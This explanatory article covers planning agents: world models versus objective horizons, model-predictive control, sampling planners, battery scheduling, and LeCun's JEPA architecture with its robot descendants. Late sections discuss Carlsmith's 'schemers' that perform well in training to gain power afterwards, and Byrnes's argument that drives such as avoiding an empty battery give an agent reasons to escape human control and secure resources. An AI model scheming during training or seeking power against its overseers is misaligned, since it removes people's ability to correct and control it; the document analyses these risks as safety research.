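# Agents with a Long-Range World Model and a Short-Range Objective

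## World models, planners and the different meanings of "horizon"

Many AI agents choose actions using a world model, which predicts how the world will change after a given action, and a planner, which uses the model to test many sequences of actions and picks the one with the best predicted score on the agent's objective. The world model may give useful predictions thirty steps ahead while the planner adds up scores over only the first five. The predictions for steps six to thirty then don't affect the agent's choice. Some robots that plan from camera images work in roughly this way. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) outlines a larger version of the design, which LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed as a route to human-level AI.

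Kenneth Craik suggested in 1943 that organisms carry "working models" of the physical world in their minds, according to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by a team at the Shanghai AI Laboratory. In the 1960s and 1970s, control engineers began using predictive models to guide machines. They mostly relied on equations or hand-built simulators, whereas recent work fits a neural network to recorded data, according to *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026).

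### The parts of the agent

The vocabulary comes from control theory and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. A *state* describes the situation at one moment, such as where a robot's hand is and whether it holds a cup. An *action* is something the agent can do, such as send a command to a motor. A *policy* is a function that maps a state directly to an action, without search. A *reward* is a numerical score for what has just happened, where higher is better. A *cost* is a reward with its sign reversed, so the agent tries to minimize it.

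Reward and cost measure only how good or bad the present moment is. In the *Introduction* to their textbook on reinforcement learning, Sutton and Barto contrast reward with the *value* of a state, which is the total reward an agent can expect to accumulate from that state onwards. A state with a poor immediate reward can have a high value because high-reward states usually follow it. Values are much harder to obtain than rewards because the agent has to estimate them from experience. A trained value estimator is called a *critic*. LeCun's cost module contains both a hard-wired "intrinsic cost", which measures immediate discomfort, and a trainable critic, which predicts future intrinsic cost.

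Researchers do not agree on what *world model* means, as the Shanghai team notes. For planning, a narrow sense is enough: a learned model that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Maes and colleagues describe it as two networks. An encoder compresses an observation, say a camera image, into a *latent state*, a compact internal description. A predictor P then computes the next latent state:

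sₜ₊₁ = P(sₜ, aₜ)

Here sₜ is the latent state at step t and aₜ is the action. Feeding each predicted state back into P produces a *rollout*, the sequence of states predicted for one candidate plan. P does not rank the states, so a world model is not a policy, as Maes and colleagues stress. Two agents with opposite aims could use the same P.

The *planner* ranks action sequences using a cost function c. It searches for the actions that minimise c(s₁, a₁) + c(s₂, a₂) + …, the predicted cost summed over H steps. Most planners of this type execute only the first action or first few and then plan again from a fresh observation, a loop called model-predictive control.

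Some agents also give later outcomes less weight, multiplying an outcome k steps away by γᵏ, where the *discount factor* γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0, only the immediate outcome counts. At γ = 0.9, an outcome ten steps away keeps about 35% of its weight. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two small fork-shaped environments in which γ alone determines the route. In one, the agent goes left when γ is below 0.5 and right when it is above. In the other, it goes left when γ is very small or very large and right in between, so raising γ does not always shift behaviour in the same direction.

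### Two routes and one world model

Suppose an agent must pick one of two routes at step 1 and cannot switch afterwards. Its world model correctly predicts the costs of both routes for all five steps.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Sum over 3 steps | Sum over 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Route B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

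A planner that imagines three steps compares 0 for A with 3 for B and picks A. A planner that imagines five steps compares 10 for A with 5 for B and picks B. Both agents have the same world model. The three-step agent ends up with 10 instead of 5, even though its model would have predicted the 10 if the planner had run it one step further.

Replanning does not rescue the agent. At step 2 a fresh three-step plan covers steps 2 to 4 and includes the cost of 10, but by then the route is fixed. If the agent could still switch at step 2, it would leave route A in time. How much harm a short plan does therefore depends on how soon choices become irreversible. (A critic could also repair the choice, by adding an estimate of the cost still to come at the end of each three-step plan.)

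A planner that rolls out all five steps can also choose route A if it discounts later steps. With full weight on step 1 and a discount factor of γ, the discounted cost is 10γ³ for route A and 1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴ for route B. Route A has the lower cost when γ is below about 0.62, so the five-step planner then makes the same choice as the three-step one.

### Four quantities with one name

Textbooks tend to use a single term here. Poole and Mackworth, in *Agent Design Space*, define the planning horizon as how far the agent "looks into the future" when deciding what to do, and they call an agent that looks only one step ahead greedy or myopic. One number is enough to describe the horizon of the simplest planner, which adds up undiscounted costs over H steps and stops. The discounted five-step planner needs two, and training adds further complications.

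| Quantity | Question it answers | What fixes it |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction range | How far ahead do the model's predictions stay informative? | The model's data, design and training |
| Rollout horizon (H) | How many steps does the planner imagine before it scores a candidate? | A setting of the planner |
| Objective horizon | After what time do outcomes stop affecting how the agent ranks its actions? | The cost function, the discount factor and any critic |
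| Training horizon | How late can an outcome still affect an update to the agent? | The training procedure, including any selection among trained agents |

A low discount factor shortens an agent's objective horizon, but unlike a fixed cut-off, it doesn't firmly limit what the agent takes into account. A planner that stops after step 3 ignores a penalty at step 4 whether it is 10 or 10 million. With a discount factor of γ = 0.5, an outcome twenty steps away still keeps roughly a millionth of its weight, which is negligible for ordinary penalties but not for a catastrophe.

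*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) reports experiments in which a short rollout horizon limited planning even when the model could predict further ahead. The researchers trained predictors for simulated robot manipulation and tested whether the predicted futures ranked an expert's actions above alternatives. With five-step rollouts, the ranking was reliable only for targets five to ten steps away. With thirty-step rollouts, a predictor still ranked the expert reliably for targets that far away. When the researchers replaced the learned model with the simulator itself, whose predictions are perfect, success with five-step rollouts still fell from 92% for targets five steps away to 41% for targets twenty steps away. Better prediction could not have closed that gap, because the planner scored candidates by closeness to a target that none of its rollouts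 could reach.

The predictor that worked at thirty steps was trained on five-step rollouts, and its training loss included no outcomes beyond the fifth step. Prediction range can therefore far exceed training horizon. One-step accuracy is a poor guide to that range. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), a reproduction of an earlier world model on a navigation task, compared three trained versions and found that the one with the lowest one-step error was the worst for long-horizon planning. The cause remains open because the comparison included only three versions, which differed in more than one respect.

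DreamerV3, a reinforcement-learning agent with a learned world model, has a rollout horizon that is separate from both its objective and its training horizon. *HaM-World* (2026) points out that DreamerV3 does not plan when it acts; a trained policy picks each action directly. The agent uses rollouts only during training, where they help a critic shape the policy. These rollouts are fifteen steps long in the official configuration. The rollout horizon is therefore zero when the agent acts, but the policy still favours actions with good later consequences.

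In the two-route example, the prediction range exceeds the objective horizon because the model predicts step 4 correctly but the three-step objective leaves it out. The objective horizon can also exceed the prediction range. Alrasheed and colleagues tested V-JEPA 2-AC, a robot world model from Meta, on recordings unlike its training data. It favoured the recorded actions when the target was one step ahead but was close to chance when the target was ten steps ahead. An agent that relied on such a model to pursue a goal ten steps away would choose almost at random, however much weight its objective gave to that goal.

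The remaining pair, objective and training horizon, matters most for safety. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built a small test where an agent repeatedly chooses between cooperating and defecting. Cooperation lowers the present reward by 1/2 and raises the next step's reward by 1. The learners had a discount factor of 0, so only the present step counted and they should have defected, which they did under ordinary policy-gradient training. The researchers then added population-based training, an outer loop that runs many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. In large populations the learners often cooperated, even though each one's objective still covered only one step.

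In a control experiment with a different outer loop, which optimised the sum of rewards over T steps, cooperation appeared only when T was greater than 1. But Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action, settled at 80 to 90% cooperation in three of five runs even without an outer loop. Its estimates mixed up the effect of the present action with that of the previous one. Setting γ to 0 is evidently not enough to guarantee short-sighted behaviour.

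In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith uses the term "incentivized episode" for the period over which outcomes can influence training updates. If training runs from January to July, it cannot penalise a model for neglecting what happens a year later. Carlsmith adds that the model's goal may still extend that far. A model that earns reward for gold coins collected within ten minutes could acquire the goal of collecting coins over all time, because both goals may earn the same reward during training. This example is hypothetical, and the argument concerns only what is possible.

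Foresight can also enter a one-step objective through the reward. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) optimises each action for its immediate reward, which the paper equates with γ = 0 or a horizon of 1. That reward includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later, but what actually happens later does not affect it. The agent can therefore learn to prepare for the future as far as the overseer can foresee it.

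News about AI also uses "time horizon" to mean the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, at which a system still succeeds about half the time. *Math for AI safety* (2026) puts this at about sixteen hours for software tasks as of May 2026. The measure is based on observed behaviour and doesn't show what the system's objective is or how far into the future it extends.

### Reasons to keep prediction and objective apart

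A model trained only to predict can learn from far more data, including internet video, which shows how objects move and people act but contains no rewards or motor commands. The Shanghai team considers the open internet the only current source of sufficiently diverse physical data. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained a video encoder on more than a million hours of such video, froze it, and then trained the predictor of V-JEPA 2-AC on under 62 hours of robot recordings with no reward or success labels. The objective is set only at planning time, when a user supplies a picture of the desired result and the planner minimises the distance between the predicted latent state and the picture's latent state.

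The system grasped and moved objects with robot arms in two laboratories that were absent from its training data. For the pick-and-place task, the researchers provided much of the foresight by supplying two intermediate pictures as well as the final one. The planner worked towards the three in turn, for 4, 10 and 4 steps.

A separate cost function is also easier to change. V-JEPA 2-AC can be given a new task by changing the goal image, without retraining. *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (2025) trains a dynamics model only on recorded states and actions, and a planner can then use the model for a variety of tasks. Separation also allows the dynamics model to be updated without changing the task. *JEPA-TTT* (2026) keeps updating its dynamics predictor after deployment while the network that scores predicted states stays frozen.

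Not every world model offers this freedom. Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026) observe in *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models* that leading model-based reinforcement-learning methods generally learn latent states tied to the training task. A latent state that omits the colour of objects, for instance, cannot support a later instruction to collect the red ones. Their design accepts new reward functions without further interaction with the environment, but only if those rewards are defined over the same symbolic features.

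Safety is a further motive. Carlsmith's "schemers" are AIs that perform well in training in order to gain power afterwards, which only makes sense if their goals extend past the episode. An agent whose objective ends after a few steps would seem to gain nothing from such a plan, however far ahead its world model can predict.

That benefit lasts only as long as the limit on the objective does, and both training and competition could erode that limit. Engineers add critics, train fast policies to imitate the planner, and train the parts together. Any of these steps could let later outcomes influence the agent's choices, as the outer loop did for one-step learners. Competition could favor agents with longer objectives. On the two routes above, an agent with a five-step objective incurs a penalty of 5, while one with a three-step objective incurs a penalty of 10, so a buyer who compares their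 results has little reason to choose the three-step agent.

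## Model-predictive control

Model-predictive control (MPC) is the standard way to run a planner whose rollouts stop after H steps. Johansson (2025), in *Linear quadratic and model predictive control*, traces it to the chemical industry, where Charles Cutler and Brian Ramaker of Shell Oil developed an early version in 1973 to run distillation columns. By 1999 engineers had documented more than 4,500 applications. Early controllers needed a specialised computer and replanned at intervals of several minutes, but current ones can replan every few milliseconds on cheap embedded chips.

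With a learned world model, one pass through the loop goes as follows:

1. The encoder turns the latest observation into a latent state s₁.
2. The planner proposes a batch of action sequences, each H actions long.
3. The world model rolls out each sequence for H steps.
4. The planner adds up the predicted costs of each rollout.
5. The planner proposes new sequences that resemble the cheapest ones, and repeats steps 3 and 4 a few times.
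6. The agent executes the first action of the resulting plan, or the first few.
7. The agent observes what happened and starts again from step 1, with the window moved forward.

The planner minimises the predicted cost summed over the H steps, often with one extra term:

J = Σₜ c(sₜ, aₜ) + V(s′)

Here t runs from 1 to H and s′ is the state after the last action. V is a *terminal cost*, which stands in for everything after the plan ends. The simplest planners leave it out.

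Replanning corrects for errors in the model. Johansson compares the loop to a racing driver whose team computed the ideal line before the race. Once rain falls or a slower car appears ahead, that line is no longer the best, and the driver has to work out a new one from the car's actual position.

### Searching for a good plan

Trying every plan is rarely possible. With ten options per action and H = 5, there are already 100,000 plans, and robot actions are usually continuous. Many planners therefore use the *cross-entropy method*, which samples plans at random and gradually narrows the sampling to the region where plans score well on the objective.

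Suppose a cart stands at position 0 and should be at position 3. Each action shifts the cart by some amount, H is 2, and each step costs the squared distance between the cart's new position and 3. The best plan is obviously to move by 3 and then by 0, at a cost of 0. The planner starts from a normal distribution for each action, with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and draws six plans (real planners draw far more):

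| Actions | Positions reached | Cost | Weight, cross-entropy method | Weight, MPPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1 | 2, 3 | 1 | 1/3 | 74% |
| 3, −2 | 3, 1 | 4 | 1/3 | 16% |
| 1, 1 | 1, 2 | 5 | 1/3 | 10% |
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 18 | 0 | under 0.1% |
| −1, 2 | −1, 1 | 20 | 0 | under 0.1% |
| −2, −1 | −2, −3 | 61 | 0 | under 0.1% |

The method keeps the few lowest-cost plans, here three, and fits a new distribution to these "elites". Their first actions are 2, 3 and 1, with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.8. Their second actions are 1, −2 and 1, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.4. The mean plan has moved from (0, 0) to (2, 0), and its cost has dropped from 18 to 2. The method samples the next six plans from this narrower distribution. After a fixed number of rounds, the planner returns the final mean, and the cart executes its first action.

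*Model predictive path integral control* (MPPI) averages all the sampled plans, giving more weight to those with lower cost, instead of averaging only the elites. In the version that Maes and colleagues implement, each plan's weight is proportional to exp(−(C − C_min)/λ), where C is its cost, C_min is the lowest cost in the batch and λ is a temperature. With λ = 2, as in the last column of the table, the weighted average is about (2.1, 0.5), which is closer to the best plan than the cross-entropy mean is. A lower temperature would shift more weight to that plan. Their version updates only the mean and leaves the spread of the samples fixed.

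*Model Predictive Path Integral Control using Covariance Variable Importance Sampling* (2015) derives the exponential weights from optimal control theory, in a form that needs only forward simulation, whereas classical methods work backwards from the end of the task. Neither sampling method needs the gradient of the cost function, so the cost can change abruptly, for instance at the edge of a road. Williams, Drews and colleagues (2017), in *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control*, used this property to drive a one-fifth-scale car aggressively around a dirt track for more than 100 kilometres of tests, with a control loop that ran 40 times a second. Longer plans and more complex actions require more samples. Planners can use gradients instead when the world model and the cost function are differentiable.

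### Why a short window can fail

A better search doesn't help if the window is too short. Rudolf Kalman pointed out in 1960 that an optimal controller is not necessarily stable, meaning that it may not bring the system back to its target and keep it there.

A textbook example has two variables, x and y. At each step the new x is 4/3 of the old x minus 2/3 of the old y, plus the action, and the new y is the old x. Without control, both variables decay to zero. The cost mainly penalises the gap between y and 2/3 of x, with weights of only 0.001 on the variables and the action. A controller can close the gap by keeping x at 1.5 times y, but because each x becomes the next y, both variables then grow by half at every step. Over a few steps, this growth adds almost nothing to the total cost.

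With H = 5, the controller makes this choice at every step, and deviations from the target grow by about 31% per step. The controller destabilises a system that would have settled by itself, even though each plan is optimal over its five steps. With H = 7, deviations shrink by about 1% per step, and with an infinite horizon they shrink by about 34%.

Engineers commonly use two repairs, often together. A *terminal constraint* requires every plan to end in a safe set of states around the target. A *terminal cost* V adds a penalty that depends on the plan's final state. Together they guarantee stability if the model is accurate and, from every state in the safe set, some action keeps the system in the set and lowers V by at least the cost of that step. After executing one action, the planner could keep the rest of its old plan and append such an action. This extended plan costs less than the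 old one by at least the cost of the executed action. The best new plan costs no more than this, so the predicted total keeps falling until the system reaches its target.

If V equals the lowest possible cost of everything after the plan, an H-step planner chooses as well as one with an infinite horizon. For the two routes described earlier, the three-step planner would add 10 to route A's cost and 2 to route B's, and correctly pick B. This V is usually unknown, so many agents use a critic's estimate instead.

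As *Model Predictive Control for Constrained Linear Positive Systems on Graphs* (2026) notes, terminal constraints generally shrink the set of starting states from which the controller works, because some states are too far from the safe set to reach it in H steps. Some engineers therefore drop terminal conditions and rely on a longer window. *Stability and Performance Guarantees for MPC Algorithms without Terminal Constraints* (2011) gives a number α such that the controller's total cost in this case is at most 1/α times the infinite-horizon optimum. If α = 0.5, for example, the cost is at most twice the optimum. *Analysis of Unconstrained Nonlinear MPC Schemes with Time Varying Control Horizons* (2012) shows that α approaches 1 as the window grows.

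The same analysis estimates how long the window must be to guarantee stability. Let M be a bound on the optimal total cost, as a multiple of the smallest possible cost of the present step. If the controller executes half of each plan before replanning, the required window grows roughly like 1.4 M, or about 140 steps for M = 100. It grows considerably faster if the controller replans after every action. These lengths are sufficient, but a shorter window may work well in a given system. A longer window can also partly substitute for a stronger terminal cost, and vice versa. For linear systems with random disturbances, *Mean-Square Stability of Continuous-Time Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (2025) proves stability under either of two conditions, one of which permits a shorter window and the other a weaker terminal cost.

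### Forecast horizons: the case of energy storage

A stable controller can still lose a lot of money. A battery operator buys electricity when it is cheap and sells it when it is expensive, with no natural end date. Operators typically plan over a window of a day or two, commit to the first day and then plan again. In *How long is long enough?*, Prat, Lusby and colleagues (2024) ask when the window is long enough that the first day's decisions are optimal for the endless problem, regardless of prices after the window. Such a window is called a *forecast horizon*.

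Their test solves the problem twice, first requiring the battery to end the window as empty as possible, then as full as possible. If the charge at the end of the first day can be the same in both runs, the window is a forecast horizon. Later prices can influence today's decision only by changing how much charge the operator wants left at the end of the window. Every possible final level lies between the two extremes, and the optimal schedule for each level lies between the schedules from the two runs. If those two schedules share the same charge at the end of the first day, that charge remains optimal whatever happens after the window.

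Some problems have no forecast horizon, meaning that no window is long enough to settle today's decision. Suppose a fast battery returns 81% of the energy put into it, today's price is 100, and every later price lies between 81 and 100. An operator who must finish with the battery empty should sell today, at the highest price, but one who must finish with it full should not, because buying the energy back would cost more than the sale brings in.

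Prat and colleagues applied the test to four simulated storage systems using Danish electricity prices from late 2024. The shortest sufficient window was often above the customary 48 hours and reached 410 hours, or about 17 days. The consequences of a shorter window varied enormously:

| Planning method | Profit, fast storage | Profit, slow storage with leakage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day, must end at the starting level | €35.11 | −€10.86 |
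| 2 days | €40.82 | €20.79 |
| 5 days | €40.85 | €40.69 |
| Forecast horizon | €40.85 | €40.76 |

A two-day window lost only 0.1% of the profit for the fast system, even though it often failed the test, but lost 49% for the slow, leaky one. The first row combines a badly chosen terminal constraint with a one-day window. The leaky system does best when nearly empty, but the constraint kept it closer to half full, and it lost money overall.

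The required window also depends on the order of prices. For one day in January, Prat and colleagues rearranged the later prices without changing their values, and the shortest sufficient window ranged from 36 to 91 hours.

All of this assumes correct price forecasts. With perfect information a longer window can't hurt, but real forecasts are less accurate further into the future. In *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling*, de-Miguel-Rodriguez, Vargunin and colleagues (2026) simulated batteries and found that the most profitable window became shorter as forecasts became less reliable. Engineers face a similar trade-off when they choose H for a learned world model.

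A planner whose window is a forecast horizon acts exactly as it would with an infinite window. An observer who saw only its actions could not tell that its window ends after, say, four days. A planner with a finite window can therefore behave optimally over an unlimited future.

### A goal one hour away

Suppose a delivery robot covers one metre per second. Each step lasts one second, H is 5, and the goal is 3,600 metres away across open ground. The cost of a state is its distance from the goal. At first no rollout comes near the goal, but the lowest-cost plan is always five steps straight towards it. The robot takes the first step of each plan, then replans, and reaches the goal after an hour.

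Every plan was five seconds long, but the objective covered the rest of the journey. The distance remaining at the end of a rollout works like a terminal cost, since 3,595 metres remaining means 3,595 more seconds of travel. Moving the goal to the opposite side of the robot therefore changes the direction of its next step, while raising H from 5 to 50 leaves that step unchanged.

H starts to matter when straight-line distance to the goal is a poor measure of progress. Suppose a U-shaped wall, 20 metres deep, blocks the way and the robot has walked inside the U. To get out, it must first move 20 metres away from the goal. Every five-step plan that starts this way looks worse than standing still, so the robot stays where it is, even if its world model could predict the whole detour correctly. A much larger H would solve the problem, because some rollouts would then lead around the wall. A cost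 that measured the length of the shortest walkable route would also solve it, even with a five-step horizon. The robot has the same goal in all three cases, and only its ability to find a way there differs.

Experiments with learned world models show both outcomes. *MemWM* (Sun and Zhu, 2026) scores a plan only by the squared distance between its last predicted latent state and the goal's latent state. Its standard planner predicts 25 steps ahead, in five blocks of five. On a task where a simulated arm must reach a point, it succeeded 90% of the time for goals 25 steps away and 88% for goals 50 steps away. By contrast, in the manipulation tests by Alrasheed and colleagues, five-step rollouts often failed for distant targets even with a perfect simulator. A likely reason is that an arm reaching for a point can usually keep getting closer, while an arm that has to move an object may first need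 to go somewhere else.

The delivery robot can also have different objective horizons for different outcomes, such as an hour for reaching the goal and five seconds for fines. Suppose its cost function counts each fine when it arrives, and its world model predicts that crossing a certain field will bring a fine ten minutes later. The fine falls outside every five-second plan made at the edge of the field, so the robot crosses.

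If the same planner's cost left out the distance term and counted only collisions and energy used at each step, the robot would avoid collisions for as long as it ran, but nothing in the cost would favor going anywhere. H is 5 in both designs, so to find out whether such an agent pursues distant outcomes, an engineer has to check whether the cost function's score for a nearby state depends on what that state makes possible later.

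## LeCun's objective-driven architecture

LeCun's position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposes building a complete agent around model-predictive control. The agent would learn how the world works mainly by watching it, as animals seem to, and then act by planning. The paper contains no experiments, and LeCun does not claim to have originated most of the ideas it combines.

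The agent has six modules:

| Module | What it does | Where its behaviour comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Turns sensor data into an estimate of the present state | Training |
| World model | Fills in what the sensors missed and predicts future states | Training |
| Cost | Gives a present or predicted state a single number, which LeCun calls its energy | Engineers fix one part, training supplies the other |
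| Actor | Proposes action sequences and improves them | Search, plus trained policies for quick reactions |
| Short-term memory | Stores past, present and predicted states with their costs | Fills up as the agent runs |
| Configurator | Adjusts the other five modules to the task at hand | LeCun leaves this open |

### Planning and reacting

Suppose a household robot has to carry a bottle from the kitchen to the dining room. In what LeCun calls *Mode-2*, the robot's perception module encodes the camera image as a state s[0]. The robot then runs the model-predictive control loop, in which the actor proposes T actions, the world model predicts the states s[1] to s[T], and the actor revises the actions to lower the total cost. The memory stores the states and their costs for training.

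In LeCun's version, unlike in classical control, the agent learns its world model and part of its cost function. Every module is differentiable, so the actor can use gradients to improve a plan, but LeCun also allows other search methods.

In *Mode-1*, a policy maps s[0] directly to an action without using the world model or the cost module. Mode-1 and Mode-2 correspond to psychologist Daniel Kahneman's fast "System 1" and slow "System 2". The agent has one world model, which the configurator retunes for each task, so the agent can plan only one complex task at a time. However, it can run several policies at once, and a policy can learn a skill by imitating what the planner chose in Mode-2.

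The configurator also sets subgoals, such as grasping the bottle before moving it. LeCun calls it the most mysterious module and does not specify how it would learn to break a task into steps. (A hierarchical version of the design has planners at several levels, each setting targets for the one below.)

### A cost without an end date

The cost of a state has two parts:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC is the *intrinsic cost* of the state, and TC is the critic's estimate of future intrinsic cost. Each is a weighted sum of simpler terms, and the configurator sets the weights. In LeCun's examples, a low battery, excessive force on the robot's joints and the pain of nearby people raise the intrinsic cost, and new experiences lower it. Engineers write the intrinsic terms, and nothing may change them afterwards. LeCun considers this necessary to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors".

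LeCun writes that the agent's ultimate goal is to minimise the intrinsic cost "over the long run", so the objective extends beyond T, the furthest point the world model predicts. A robot that plans ten seconds ahead may still head for its charger an hour before the battery runs out, because the critic has learned that a low charge far from a charger tends to precede high costs.

The objective's time horizon depends on how the critic is trained. In the simplest version, the critic takes a stored state and learns to predict the intrinsic cost recorded δ steps later, so an agent making a T-step plan can account for costs up to T + δ steps away. LeCun also allows for critics that predict discounted future costs, with no fixed limit on how far ahead those costs can be.

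The design's objective therefore extends beyond its short rollout. To make the objective end after T steps, an engineer would have to remove the critic and make sure that no intrinsic term scored a state by what it makes possible later, the way the delivery robot's distance term did.

### Learning to predict without a reward

LeCun's preferred world model is a *joint-embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA), which predicts latent states instead of pixels. A model trained to predict every pixel would waste most of its capacity on unpredictable details, such as the exact ripples on a pond or the movement of every leaf on a tree. A JEPA can leave such details out of its latent states.

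Let x be a stretch of video and y what comes next. One encoder turns x into a latent state s(x), another turns y into s(y), and a predictor tries to compute the second from the first. The error is

E = D(s(y), Pred(s(x), z))

where D measures the distance between the real and the predicted latent state. The extra variable z stands for whatever x does not reveal. If x shows a car approaching a fork in the road, z can indicate whether it turns left or right. A model used for planning also receives the agent's action as an input.

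Minimising E alone leads to *collapse*. If the encoders output the same vector for every video, the prediction is always perfect and the model has learned nothing. LeCun therefore gives four training criteria:

1. s(x) should carry as much information as possible about x.
2. s(y) should carry as much information as possible about y.
3. s(y) should be easy to predict from s(x).
4. z should carry as little information as possible.

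The fourth blocks another shortcut, in which the predictor ignores the video and copies the answer from z. It could do this if z were as large as s(y). When z can take only two values, the predictor can make only two guesses for a given x, so it must get the rest of the answer from x.

VICReg, a method from LeCun's group at Meta, is one way to meet the first two criteria. It requires each component of the latent state to vary across a batch of examples and penalises components that vary together. Older contrastive methods show the model mismatched pairs of x and y and train it to give them a high error. LeCun expects contrastive methods to scale badly, because the number of mismatched pairs needed can grow exponentially with the size of the latent state.

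The world model is trained without reward, since its target is the encoding of what happened next. Goals can still influence the model indirectly. LeCun suggests adding outputs that predict task-relevant variables, to steer the encoder towards useful information. An agent that gathers its own data will also learn most about the places its drives lead it to, which is why LeCun wants a curiosity term in the intrinsic cost.

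### Two working descendants

V-JEPA 2-AC, the robot world model that Meta released in 2025, and LeWorldModel, a much smaller model from 2026, implement part of LeCun's design. Both have an encoder, a predictor and a planner that uses the cross-entropy method, but they lack a critic, a configurator and intrinsic drives. Their cost is the distance to a goal image in latent space.

| | V-JEPA 2-AC | LeWorldModel |
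|---|---|---|
| Parameters | About 1 billion in the encoder, 300 million in the predictor | 15 million in total |
| Training data | Internet video, then robot recordings | 10,000 to 20,000 recorded episodes per simulated task |
| Plans sampled per round | 800 | 300 |
| Rounds of refinement | 10 | 30 on one task, 10 on the others |
| Rollout horizon | 1 step | 5 steps of 5 actions each |
| Executed before replanning | 1 action | All 25 actions |
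| Planning time | 16 seconds per action | Under 1 second per plan |

Assran and colleagues trained V-JEPA 2 on video by hiding parts of each clip and having the model predict their latent states. A slowly updated copy of the encoder supplied the targets. They then trained the robot predictor on four-second clips, partly on single steps and partly on two-step rollouts, to make it more robust to its own errors.

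The planner used a horizon of one step, a single movement of at most about 13 centimetres. In 20 trials per task, ten in each of two laboratories, the robot picked up and placed a cup 80% of the time and a box 65% of the time. Octo, a model that maps images directly to actions, succeeded 15% and 10% of the time, even though its developers had trained it on more than a million robot trajectories and Assran and colleagues had fine-tuned it on the same robot dataset. V-JEPA 2-AC had lower success rates when the task was only to grasp the object, at 65% for the cup and 25% for the box.

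The researchers also tried planning with Cosmos, an Nvidia model that generates video. It took four minutes to plan each action, even with a tenth as many samples as V-JEPA 2-AC, and never completed the pick-and-place task. At 18 actions per attempt, V-JEPA 2-AC would spend about five minutes planning and Cosmos over an hour.

These results depended on human help. The researchers tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked, and they supplied the intermediate goal images, a job LeCun assigns to the configurator. Assran and colleagues note that picking and placing without these images would need longer plans, because the robot must first take actions that do not bring the scene closer to the final goal image.

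LeWorldModel shows that a JEPA can also work on a small budget. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, trained the encoder and predictor together from raw pixels, on one graphics processor in a few hours. Their loss has only two terms:

loss = prediction error + 0.1 × SIGReg

SIGReg prevents collapse by pushing the latent states towards a bell-shaped distribution. It projects them onto 1,024 random directions and measures how much each projection differs from a standard bell curve. The difference is large if all the latent states coincide. PLDM, an earlier model of this kind, needed seven loss terms whose weights were hard to balance.

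On Push-T, where an agent must push a T-shaped block into position, LeWorldModel's success rate was 18% higher than PLDM's. It also beat DINO-WM, whose frozen image encoder was trained on about 124 million images, and planned up to 48 times faster. DINO-WM was slightly better at moving a cube with a robot arm. PLDM and DINO-WM both did better than LeWorldModel on the simplest task, in which a dot moves between two rooms. LeWorldModel's latent states recorded the dot's position about as well as PLDM's, so Maes and colleagues suspect that the predictor or the planning procedure caused its lower score.

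For most of these tasks, the researchers chose goals 25 actions ahead in a recorded episode, exactly as far as one plan extends. The results therefore provide little evidence about performance on goals beyond the rollout. Maes and colleagues list short planning horizons among the model's limitations and propose hierarchical models as a remedy.

### AMI Labs in late 2026

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and started a company, AMI Labs, to build world models, as Dina reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026). Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that the company has $1.03 billion in funding. AMI has revealed little about its technology, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch article from September. So outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the 2022 design AMI is building, or whether its systems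 have critics and guardrails.

In late October 2026, LeCun and Randall Balestriero, a co-author of LeWorldModel, published a study in which a small model given suitable data represented the world better than a language model 660 times its size (Cadot, *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*, 2026). LeCun has also worked with colleagues at New York University on a world model that adapts while it plans, for instance when an object turns out to be lighter than expected (NYU CDS, *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training*, 2026).

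### Guardrail costs and Byrnes's objection

In LeCun's architecture, engineers can add safety rules as *guardrail costs*, which are intrinsic cost terms that become large when a predicted state is dangerous. Suppose the household robot is carrying a knife. It can walk close to a child, at a task cost of 2, or take a detour, at a cost of 5. A guardrail that adds 100 whenever the knife is near a person raises the cost of the direct route to 102, so the planner picks the detour. The robot needs no training examples of avoiding children, and the same rule applies to new tasks.

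LeCun mentions guardrails only once in the 2022 paper, when he warns that the agent's basic drives may become hard to control if the configurator can reweight the intrinsic terms in complicated ways. He therefore prefers to keep any reweighting of the intrinsic cost simple. In the knife example, cutting the guardrail's weight to 0.01 would lower the cost of the dangerous route to 3, and the robot would take it.

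Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, disputes the broader claim that this architecture leads to "controllable and steerable" AI. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), he argues that nobody yet knows how to write an intrinsic cost that would make a highly capable agent docile or kind.

Some of LeCun's proposed drives, however, give an agent reasons to escape human control. An agent with a drive to avoid an empty battery has a reason to secure its own power supply if it predicts that people may decline to recharge it. Pain and curiosity create similar reasons. Byrnes argues that deleting these three drives would not be enough, because an agent with a useful goal, such as designing a better solar cell, also benefits from power and resources. This part of the objection depends on the goal being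 long-run, since a robot whose objective covered only its battery charge over the next ten seconds would gain nothing from securing next year's electricity.

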